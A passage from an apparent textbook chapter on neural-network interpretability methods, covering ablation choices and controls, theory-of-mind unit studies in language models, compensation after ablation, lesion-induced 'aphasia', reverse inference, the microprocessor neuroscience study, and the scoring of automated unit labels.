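One could object that a network still carries out one particular computation, even if researchers can't tell which. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that identifying the computation requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Their example supports both points, since two extra interventions were enough to identify it. But this was easy because they already knew how the network worked and could choose the right interventions. In a large model, a backup pathway might operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which ones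 to test.

They also claim that most common interpretability questions have this problem. The evidence comes largely from exhaustive studies of very small networks, including random ones, and from reports that explanations of larger models change with minor choices in the analysis. These findings give reason to expect ambiguity in large models, but they don't measure how common it is. Where several explanations fit equally well, they recommend publishing all of them instead of just the one the method returned.

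## Switching units off to test whether they matter

A recording can show that a unit responds to a condition, and ablating the unit tests whether the model depends on it. The researcher has to decide what value should replace the unit's activation, how many units to change, which other units to compare them with, and which abilities the ablation should leave intact.

### What to put in place of an activation

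Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can be an unusual value. If a unit normally stays between 9 and 11, a zero gives later layers an input unlike any they had in training, and the model may fail for that reason rather than because information is missing. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs, which keeps the constant part of its signal and removes the variation. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B to zero, accuracy nearly halved, but setting them to their usual values left accuracy unchanged. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input, chosen at random. This value is normal for the unit, but the result depends on which input is chosen, so the researcher has to average over several.

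Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. Let $a$ be a unit's activation on the statement the model is reading, and $m$ the midpoint between $a$ and the unit's activation on the other statement. Replacing $a$ with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

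At a dose of 1, the unit has its normal activation. At 0, its activation is the same on both statements, and at −1 it has the value it normally has on the opposite statement. The table shows the doses for an invented unit whose activation is 6 on the true statement, 2 on the false one, and 5 on average over a larger dataset.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
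|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Dataset average (5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

None of the three replacements removes the signal. Setting the unit to zero doubles the signal on both statements but reverses it only on the true one. The model might then call every statement false, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit helps only with true statements. With matched pairs, the researcher can use the midpoint of each pair instead.

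### How many units, and compared with what

Ablating too few units may have no effect if other units carry the same information, while ablating too many can damage the model's abilities in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, for example, found that ablating a random 5% of units did nearly as much harm as ablating the 5% selected for grammar. A study should therefore test several percentages and report the results for all of them.

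The comparison units matter as much as the selected ones. Ablating a random set of the same size shows how much harm to expect from removing that many units, and repeating this with new random sets shows how much the harm varies. Ablating unresponsive units, those with t-values near zero, tests more directly whether responding to the contrast predicts importance.

Neither kind of control ensures that the two ablations are equally large. Suppose a researcher sets 100 selected units with activations of 3 to zero, then separately does the same to 100 random units with activations of 0.5. The first ablation moves the activations by a distance of √(100 × 3²) = 30 and the second by only 5. Ablating the selected units could then do more harm just because their activations were larger. A better control uses units with activations of similar size.

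The controls should also come from the same layers. A layer's output is a running sum, so setting one of its coordinates to zero at layer 20 deletes everything the earlier layers added to it. The same ablation at layer 2 deletes much less but leaves more layers for the damage to spread through.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the measure of performance among the choices that studies often leave implicit. If a model has only two answers to choose from and an ablation lowers the probability of the right one from 95% to 55%, the right answer is still the more likely one, so a study that reports only accuracy would record no effect.

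### Single and double dissociation

A drop in accuracy after switching off a set of units is weak evidence of what those units do unless other abilities survive. In a single dissociation, an ablation harms one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second ablation that harms the second ability and spares the first. The table gives invented accuracies in per cent.

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
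|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 90 |
| Set A ablated | 60 | 88 |
| Set B ablated | 89 | 62 |

The first two rows show a single dissociation, which suggests that set A specialises in grammar. The grammar test might instead be more sensitive to damage of any kind, but the third row rules this out, because switching off set B harms arithmetic and leaves grammar almost unchanged. Han and colleagues came close to this pattern when they found that damaging language neurons left reasoning largely intact and damaging physical-reasoning neurons left sentences well formed.

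Even a double dissociation does not prove that a network has two separate modules. Plaut and Shallice (1993) produced double dissociations by damaging small networks that had no separate modules (cited in Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*). A double dissociation shows that two abilities depend on the network's parts to different degrees.

A model that scores close to guessing before the ablation can also produce a false dissociation, because it has no room to fall.

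### Two tests of theory-of-mind units

AlKhamissi and colleagues had found theory-of-mind units in four of ten models. Two later studies ran larger tests and reached different conclusions.

Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion weights. The researchers used the same two localizers as AlKhamissi and colleagues, with ten stories per condition for theory of mind and 100 sums per condition for arithmetic. For each localizer, they set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage to what happened when they zeroed the 1% with the lowest t-values or each of 15 random sets.

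They measured theory of mind with three sets of questions about false beliefs. One used short stories about moved objects, another longer narratives, and the third conversations that characters join and leave. For arithmetic units, they used MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, and two sets of questions about images.

Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, ablating the units with the lowest t-values lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top units or the random ones, but as explained earlier, those units may respond to arithmetic too.

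The group also used the arithmetic units to test for a dissociation. If the localizers had worked, ablating the theory-of-mind units should have lowered accuracy on belief questions more than ablating the arithmetic units. Ablating the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more on all three collections.

The small number of stories may explain part of this, since the theory-of-mind localizer may have selected units almost at random. The arithmetic localizer had ten times as many stimuli, so it probably selected units that respond to the difference between the sums. Those units might do something that belief questions also require, such as holding several facts in context.

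Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed the shortage of stimuli. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new ones, modelled on material from brain studies, with 100 for each of 14 conditions. The conditions formed four groups:

| Group | Target stimuli | Control stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | False beliefs, unfulfilled desires | Outdated records, descriptions of people or things, mechanical causes |
| Communication | Deceitful or ironic remarks | Literal or meaningless remarks |
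| Economic games | What a player believes | What a player ends up with |
| Moral intent | Knowingly harming someone | Accidentally harming oneself |

They made eight localizers from these groups. Five compared all the target stimuli with all the controls, one for each group and one for all the groups combined. The other three were stricter and scored each unit by its lowest t-value across all pairings of a target condition with a control condition. A unit with a t-value of 6 against outdated records but 0.5 against descriptions of people would score 0.5.

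The group selected only units with a statistically significant score, up to 1% of the model. They set these units to zero in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units with t-values close to zero. They tested the models on theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For each model, they kept only the datasets on which it had scored above chance, which left 19 to 24 per model. They used two further collections to test general language ability.

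The table gives results pooled across all models and localizers. Each estimate comes from a regression, and a positive number means a larger fall in accuracy.

| Effect of ablating the selected units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Further fall compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Fall on pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
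| Further fall compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Fall on general language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Further fall on pragmatics compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Regressions of this kind normally use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. For a model that is 70% accurate, a fall of 0.25 would be about 5.5 percentage points and a fall of 0.06 about 1.3 points. Switching off the control units thus reduced theory-of-mind performance roughly three-quarters as much as switching off the selected ones.

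The intervals for general language include zero, but the first interval also includes a fall larger than the one on theory of mind, so the data can't show that language was spared. Tsvilodub and colleagues count the inclusion of zero as support for their prediction that language would survive. The direct test of a dissociation, in the last row, is inconclusive.

The pooled estimates also combine localizers with very different results. The next table shows how much more the selected units mattered than the control units for theory of mind.

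| Localizer | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Beliefs | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Beliefs, strict | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and communication, strict | −0.04 | −0.17 to 0.09 |
| Communication | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.08 |
| All groups together | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.08 |
| Moral intent | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.02 |
| Communication, strict | −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.02 |

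Five of the eight localizers did not beat the control. The pooled effect depends almost entirely on the economic games localizer, since the other seven estimates average about 0.01. It is also the only localizer for which switching off the selected units clearly harmed general language, with an estimate of 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64). Its control questions have sums of money as answers, so it may have selected units that prepare a verbal answer, which the other tests also require.

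Answer format may also explain why the communication localizers failed, which Tsvilodub and colleagues found puzzling. The model had to label each remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, so the right answer always differed between the target and control conditions. The selected units were concentrated in the last layers, where a network computes its next word, so they may have distinguished the labels without doing any of the reasoning about the speaker.

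The belief localizer provides the best evidence, because its advantage over the control would be about 6 points for a model with 70% accuracy. But it is unclear whether its units deal with beliefs. The group also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which a text lists the contents of several boxes and the model must choose what one of them contains. For most localizers, including this one, ablation harmed entity tracking more than it harmed theory of mind or pragmatics. A false-belief story also requires tracking where an object is. Of the four control conditions in the belief group, only the outdated records involve something that has since changed, so the contrast could select units that track changes. The strict version should select fewer such units, and its estimate is lower, but the difference between the two versions is within the margin of error.

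### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind stimuli | 10 per condition | 100 per condition |
| Activation recorded | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
| Units ablated | Highest 1% by signed t-value | Significant units with the largest t-values of either sign, up to 1% |
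| Controls | Lowest t-values; 15 random sets | t-values near zero |
| Answer | Letter the model generates | Option with the highest average log-probability |
| Test data | Fixed collections | Only datasets with above-chance scores |

Although their conclusions differ, both studies may have measured the same small effect, because an average advantage of 1.3 points would be hard to detect in a comparison of 11 models. Tsvilodub and colleagues also combined units that respond more to the target with units that respond more to the control, at least for their five simpler localizers, whereas Jamaa and colleagues treated the two kinds as opposites. If both kinds matter, switching off the combined set should do more harm than switching off a set with only one kind.

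The scoring method could widen the gap. A damaged model might still rank the right answer highest but fail to produce its letter. Jamaa and colleagues would count this as an error, and such errors would add noise to every condition. Units with t-values near zero would also be a less strict control than random units if they matter less than average.

Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so none of these explanations has been tested. A useful next step would be to run the larger belief localizer with random controls matched for layer and activation size, and to include entity tracking among the abilities that should remain intact when the units are switched off.

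### Selective units that hardly matter

Doubts that selective units are important go back to work on image networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues measured how much more strongly each unit responded to one class of image than to the others, then ablated the units one at a time. In the early layers, the more selective units tended to matter less, and in the later layers, selectivity was unrelated to importance. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that most of these ablations had little effect.

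A reply soon showed that the result depends on what the researcher measures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes average accuracy, but found that it can severely reduce accuracy on a few classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds, for example, greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise scenes with beds. In a network with 300 classes, a fall of 30 points in one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Researchers should therefore test how removing a selective unit affects the ability it appears to serve, as well as other abilities.

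Redundancy can hide a unit's importance even on the right test, as in the earlier example of two units that both copied the input. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns of this and cites experiments that removed many units at once, in which selectivity seemed to help the network.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units, because it shows what one trained network depends on, and another may do the same task differently. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity was necessary by penalising it during training. Networks could perform well without it, and sometimes did better.

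### Compensation after an ablation

When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts can also change their output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

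One study measured the importance of each attention or feed-forward block in two ways. Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, the first measure was how much that output directly raised the score of the model's preferred word. The second was how far the word's final score fell when the block's output was replaced with its value from another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts. For most blocks and prompts, this fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a block also deprives later blocks of its output. The two measures were only weakly related except in the late layers.

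The later blocks explained the gap. In the examples that the group describes, removing the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more to the same word. Some late feed-forward blocks normally lowered the word's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Invented figures show the combined effect:

| Contribution to the score of "baseball" | Intact | Layer 18 attention removed |
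|---|---|---|
| Layer 18 attention | 3.0 | 0 |
| Layer 20 attention | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The block contributed 3.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.3. A researcher who relied on the ablation would underestimate its contribution by more than half.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, might teach the network to compensate for missing parts. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause of the compensation they found. On average, the model compensated only partially.

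Ahmad and colleagues propose that nothing new switches on after an ablation. In their account, some later neurons always oppose an earlier one, and removing the earlier signal reduces their opposition. They describe a later neuron's contribution to the right answer as a straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the earlier neuron, and "own" is what the later neuron contributes at a dose of zero. If own is 0 and $\gamma$ is −1, the later neuron contributes −1 to the right answer in the intact model and 0 when the dose is zero. The same rule applies in both cases, but the change makes the later neuron seem to compensate for the loss of the earlier one.

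They tested this on judgements of true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

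These results are good evidence of standing opposition within the range of normal activations, but the response levelled off outside that range. The group also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may differ elsewhere. They tested one kind of judgement in four models and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, which is too little to support their claim to have found a single explanation for compensation.

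### Unselective units that do matter

A unit can be essential even if it responds equally to both conditions. For example, the next layer may subtract this unit's activation from another's to cancel variation that both share. Ablating the unit would then ruin the result, but a localizer would never select it.

An ablation can also make an irrelevant unit look essential by creating a combination of activations that normally never occurs. Suppose a later neuron outputs

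$$\max(0,\ u_1 - u_2 - 5)$$

and that $u_1$ and $u_2$ always stay within 1 of each other. The neuron is then silent on every normal input. If both units are at 8 and a researcher sets $u_2$ to zero, the neuron outputs 3 and may change the model's answer. Replacing $u_2$ with an average value of 4 would leave the neuron silent.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures from normal activations across a wide range of intervention methods, and distinguished harmless cases from those that activate mechanisms the network doesn't normally use. An intervention can produce the expected answer through such a mechanism. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common this is in practice. To test ways of detecting it, the paper modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect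 on the benchmark prompts, so the true mechanism is known.

### Damaged models and aphasia

Most ablation studies measure the damage with a single accuracy score. Neurologists look at the kinds of errors a patient makes, and two studies from 2026 do the same for language models. They compare damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and often lacks small grammatical words, while understanding remains relatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but carries little meaning, and understanding is poor.

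Roll and colleagues damaged five models with about a billion weights each. They zeroed weights rather than activations, so the damage applied to every input. Each lesion removed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix in one layer, chosen from four matrices in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. The damaged models then answered 20 prompts, and another language model checked the answers for symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing grammatical words and repetition. The full study has 112,426 scored records from 2,528 lesions.

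Lesions to attention blocks and feed-forward blocks caused symptoms at similar rates, with at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers respectively. Feed-forward lesions more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions more often led to problems with fluency and word form. These differences were reliable but small, at about 2 percentage points or less for most symptoms, and they remained when the group replaced weights with their average instead of zero.

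The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Lesions in early layers tended to cause problems with grammar and meaning, and lesions a little past the middle caused more false starts and malformed words. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. In a follow-up on a model with 7 billion weights, removing a matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the difference between the two kinds of block reappeared only after damage to several layers at once. Larger models may therefore have more redundancy, although the follow-up was much smaller than the main study.

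The damaged models broke down differently from people. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech for the same symptoms, most of them from people with aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' answers, but repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' answers. The researchers treat the lesions as stress tests and do not infer what a component normally does from the symptoms that appear when it is removed.

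*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) took the opposite approach and searched for lesions that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. It tested 11 models on two tasks, retelling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers scored how closely each answer resembled the target. The search ranked attention heads by the effect of removing each one, removed progressively more until the answer reached the target, and then restored any whose removal proved unnecessary.

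The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. But it used the same answer to choose the heads and to judge success, which is a form of circular analysis. Answers to other prompts provide an independent test, and lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 of them. The lesions still did general damage, reducing the typical number of correct answers on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition from 8.5 to 4. Steering produced the intended type on new prompts far more often.

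This test does not support the study's conclusion that language functions can be isolated in separate circuits. The lesions for the two types of aphasia also overlapped. A median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were in the larger one too, about three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's as well. The lesions did not produce a double dissociation, which would require removing each set of heads to have a different effect on the same new prompts.

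## Naming what a unit or pattern does

Researchers usually name units after the contrast that selected them. For example, they call units that respond more to false-belief stories than to control texts "theory-of-mind units". When the same units become active on another text, researchers may conclude that the model is reasoning about someone's beliefs. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about when this kind of inference is justified.

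### From activity back to a process

In a typical imaging experiment, researchers start with a mental process and look for the activity that accompanies it. Reverse inference means inferring the process from the activity. Poldrack (2006) wrote in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used it, often by citing earlier studies that found the same region active during some process. In one study of rats, for example, the striatum was more active while mothers suckled their pups than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

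In 2011, the *New York Times* published an article claiming that people literally love their iPhones, based on activity in a brain region called the insula. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter that activity there could reflect any of several mental processes.

Reverse inference is therefore rarely proof, but it can provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})\,P(\text{no process})}$$

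Suppose a set of units in a language model is active on 80% of inputs that need theory of mind and on 20% of the others. If half of all inputs need it, activity means theory of mind with a probability of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

If only a tenth of inputs need it, the probability is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

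Suppose some units are four times as likely to be active on a text involving a false belief as on any other text. If half the texts involve false beliefs, about 80% of the texts that activate the units will involve one. If only one text in a hundred does, that share falls to about 4%, although the units respond in the same way. A localizer study normally uses equal numbers of target and control stimuli, so the units will look far more convincing as false-belief detectors in the study than they would on ordinary text, where false beliefs are rare.

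Poldrack applied the rule to the common inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means someone is using language. He took his figures from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. If a comparison had a 50% chance of involving language beforehand, activity in the region raises that to 69%. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. Most comparisons in the database did not involve language, so fewer than half of those that activated the region were language comparisons. The increase in odds also depended on the region's size. It was a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide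 and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

Counts like these are also the best defence of reverse inference. A researcher who knows how often a region is active when a process is present and when it is absent can calculate how strongly activity there indicates the process, without assuming that the region does only one thing. But databases contain only what people chose to study and publish, and their categories are coarse. BrainMap, for instance, did not divide reasoning into kinds.

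For a network, a researcher could produce the equivalent table by running one model on thousands of tasks and recording how often the units pass a fixed threshold on each. The table would not be missing results that journals had rejected. The researcher would still need to choose sensible task categories and estimate how common each one is from a sample of the texts the model actually receives.

The same recordings can also support a safer kind of argument, which Henson (2006) called forward inference. Researchers use qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between theories. Suppose one theory is that a model handles false beliefs and outdated records by the same process, and another is that it uses two. Clearly different patterns for closely matched stimuli would favour the second theory, and the researcher would not have to name what any unit does.

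### Neuroscience methods applied to a chip

A researcher can use Bayes' rule to compare only the processes they have listed, and the right one may be missing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Engineers know completely how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers and a circuit that does arithmetic. The simulation let Jonas and Kording record and alter each of its 3,510 transistors. They studied the start of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviour.

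"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that damaged a simulated chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether three video games could still draw their first image. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when damaged, and 186 stopped just one. No part of the chip is specific to a game, although the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of those 186 as Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and a game fails if it needs the damaged circuit.

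Next, Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few switched on much more often at a particular brightness, much like neurons in visual cortex. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspect that both brightness and switching changed from one stage of the game to the next.

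Correlations between transistors also resembled those in brain recordings. Most pairs in a sample of 64 were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch at once. This combination revealed nothing about the chip's design, although neuroscientists often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

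The most accurate result came from reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but no one could learn from a list of them that the chip decodes instructions.

The lesion and brightness analyses, like localizers, could only produce labels that the experimenters had built into them. They compared games and pixels, but the chip's parts differ in the operations they perform. Jonas and Kording note that a program repeating a single arithmetic operation would have made the lesions more informative.

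### How far the comparison holds

Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from a processor to a brain. Engineers designed the chip, its parts are all of one type, and it has far less parallel activity than a brain. Michael Lewicki, a specialist in neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that the two cases "are not really comparable", if only because whole fields of researchers have spent decades developing tools and theories for the brain. But he agreed that more data would not be enough without a theory, and compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton.

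In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that a damaged chip usually either runs or crashes, while damage to a brain tends to change behaviour more subtly. He also argues that Jonas and Kording left out the useful method of stimulating small groups of elements and observing the effects. With this method, a researcher could learn how one transistor works, then a logic gate, then an adder, and eventually describe the whole chip. The method depends on finding the right modules at each step, and nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

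In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trained networks as a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs, as neurons roughly do, and acquire their roles through learning. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. A researcher who already knows how a chip works may credit a method with finding the answer, but has to test an explanation of a trained network by turning it into a prediction and running a further experiment.

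These replies weaken the lesion result more than the other results. A language model often loses accuracy gradually as researchers ablate more units, so "the game did not start" is a cruder measure than most ablation studies use. The brightness result applies more directly to networks because it requires only two quantities that change together, and text contains many such pairs.

### What a label leaves out

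We can label a unit accurately and still know very little about how the network works. In the story used earlier, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out. If certain units respond whenever a story contains a false belief like Anna's about where her keys are, we know when those units are active but not what they compute.

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. Applied to the story, they might look like this:

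| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Work out where Anna thinks the keys are, because the text that follows depends on it |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it take? | Keep a record for each character and update it only with events that the character sees |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | Particular attention heads and feed-forward neurons |

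A localizer gives part of an answer at the lowest level, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, because different algorithms can solve the same problem. The model might keep a record for each character, or it might keep a single list of events and, when the question comes, search back for the last one that Anna saw. Both methods give "drawer", and both could produce units that respond to false-belief stories. But the activations should already contain Anna's version before the question if the model keeps a record for each character, and only afterwards if it searches.

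Researchers also disagree about what an explanation at the lower levels should describe. Barack and Krakauer (2021), in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, distinguish two traditions in neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thought through specific neurons and the signals they pass along their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through patterns across whole populations of neurons. On this view, each pattern is a point in a space, thinking is movement within that space or a transformation from one space to another, and which neuron does what is secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that the Sherringtonian view has a limited ability to explain cognition.

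For Anna's story, a population account might be that the activations move from a "drawer" region to a "shelf" region if she sees Ben move the keys, and otherwise stay in the "drawer" region. A circuit account would identify the attention heads that transmit information about the move and the neurons that stop it when she is out. A population account suits the residual stream, because single units there need not mean anything. However, it does not identify which blocks cause the activations to move, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of removing one. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a conference session that included Barack and Krakauer, looked for ways to combine the two accounts.

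### Carrying the lessons over to AI

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many interpretability studies find the components that affect a behaviour and then treat their location as the explanation. In their example of factual recall, researchers had located facts in the middle feed-forward blocks of a GPT model, but later work showed that editing the blocks where a fact is found is not necessarily an effective way to change it. Neuroscientists similarly knew for a long time which brain regions speech involves, but made progress on what each region does only after proposing specific steps for the computation.

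Their remedy is to explain a model at Marr's three levels plus a fourth, between algorithm and implementation, that lists the basic operations available to the network. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The computational problem is to complete a fact from its subject and relation. One possible algorithm raises the scores of words linked to France and of words linked to capitals, combines the two sets of scores and picks the highest. The basic operation could be a memory lookup, in which one set of weights detects a pattern and another adds the associated information. Feed-forward blocks can implement this lookup.

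Each level limits what can be true at the others. If a transformer cannot perform a proposed computation, the proposal is wrong however well it fits the recordings. Knowing the algorithm also helps predict where the model might fail. "Sydney" has strong links to Australia and, as a famous large city, some link to capitals, so a model that combined scores for these links might prefer it to "Canberra". A model that looked up the whole fact at once would be less likely to make that mistake.

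Vilas and colleagues also warn against expecting a complete low-level description of a system to be enough to explain how it works. Large projects to map the brain's connections raised this hope, but Vilas and colleagues cite critics who think the projects delivered much less than they promised. Jonas and Kording had every connection on their chip and still had difficulty explaining how it worked.

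Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which would probably expose a hypothesis if it were false. Researchers can check a method's severity by applying it to a system whose design they know. Vilas and colleagues also recommend comparing rival mechanisms, explaining the model's errors as well as its successes, and checking whether the explanation holds for other subjects, larger models and prompts that ordinary users write. They illustrate their framework with other groups' findings on factual recall, but they don't test whether researchers who follow it produce better explanations than those who don't.

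### Scoring labels by their predictions

A full mechanism is expensive to work out. It is much cheaper to ask whether a label predicts a unit's activations on new text, and researchers have automated this for large numbers of units and autoencoder features. As in Heap and colleagues' tests on random transformers, a language model first writes a label for each unit. In the method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a second model then sees only the label and a text, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}$ over all tokens:

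$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

This is called simulation scoring. In detection, another common method, the second model only judges whether a whole text should activate the unit. The test with marked tokens that Heap and colleagues used is called fuzzing.

Methods for testing labels penalise different faults. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), detection gives low scores to labels that are too narrow, because they miss some of the activating texts, but it penalises labels that are slightly too broad less. Asking a model to write new texts that fit the label has the opposite bias, since a broad label leads to texts that do not activate the unit. Showing people only a unit's top examples, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes as perhaps the most common method, cannot penalise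 breadth at all, because even the label "contains at least one word" would fit every example.

The choice of comparison texts can also hide an overly broad label. Suppose a unit responds only to false-belief stories but is labeled "stories about people". If the label fits all 100 activating texts and 5 of 100 random ones, its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups) is (100% + 95%)/2 = 97.5%. If the comparison texts are instead stories in which everyone's beliefs are true, the label fits all of them too, and the balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

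A high score can come from the way the software prepares the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features from GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such labels. The software had cut the activating texts so that the strongest activation was nearly always on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the website had not saved them, but a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969 without relying on the uncertain part of the reconstruction.

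OpenAI's simulation data had a similar flaw. Each file listed the unit's top texts first, so a rule could ignore both the label and the text and simply predict activity on the first five texts and none on the rest. This rule reached a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels reached 0.160. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

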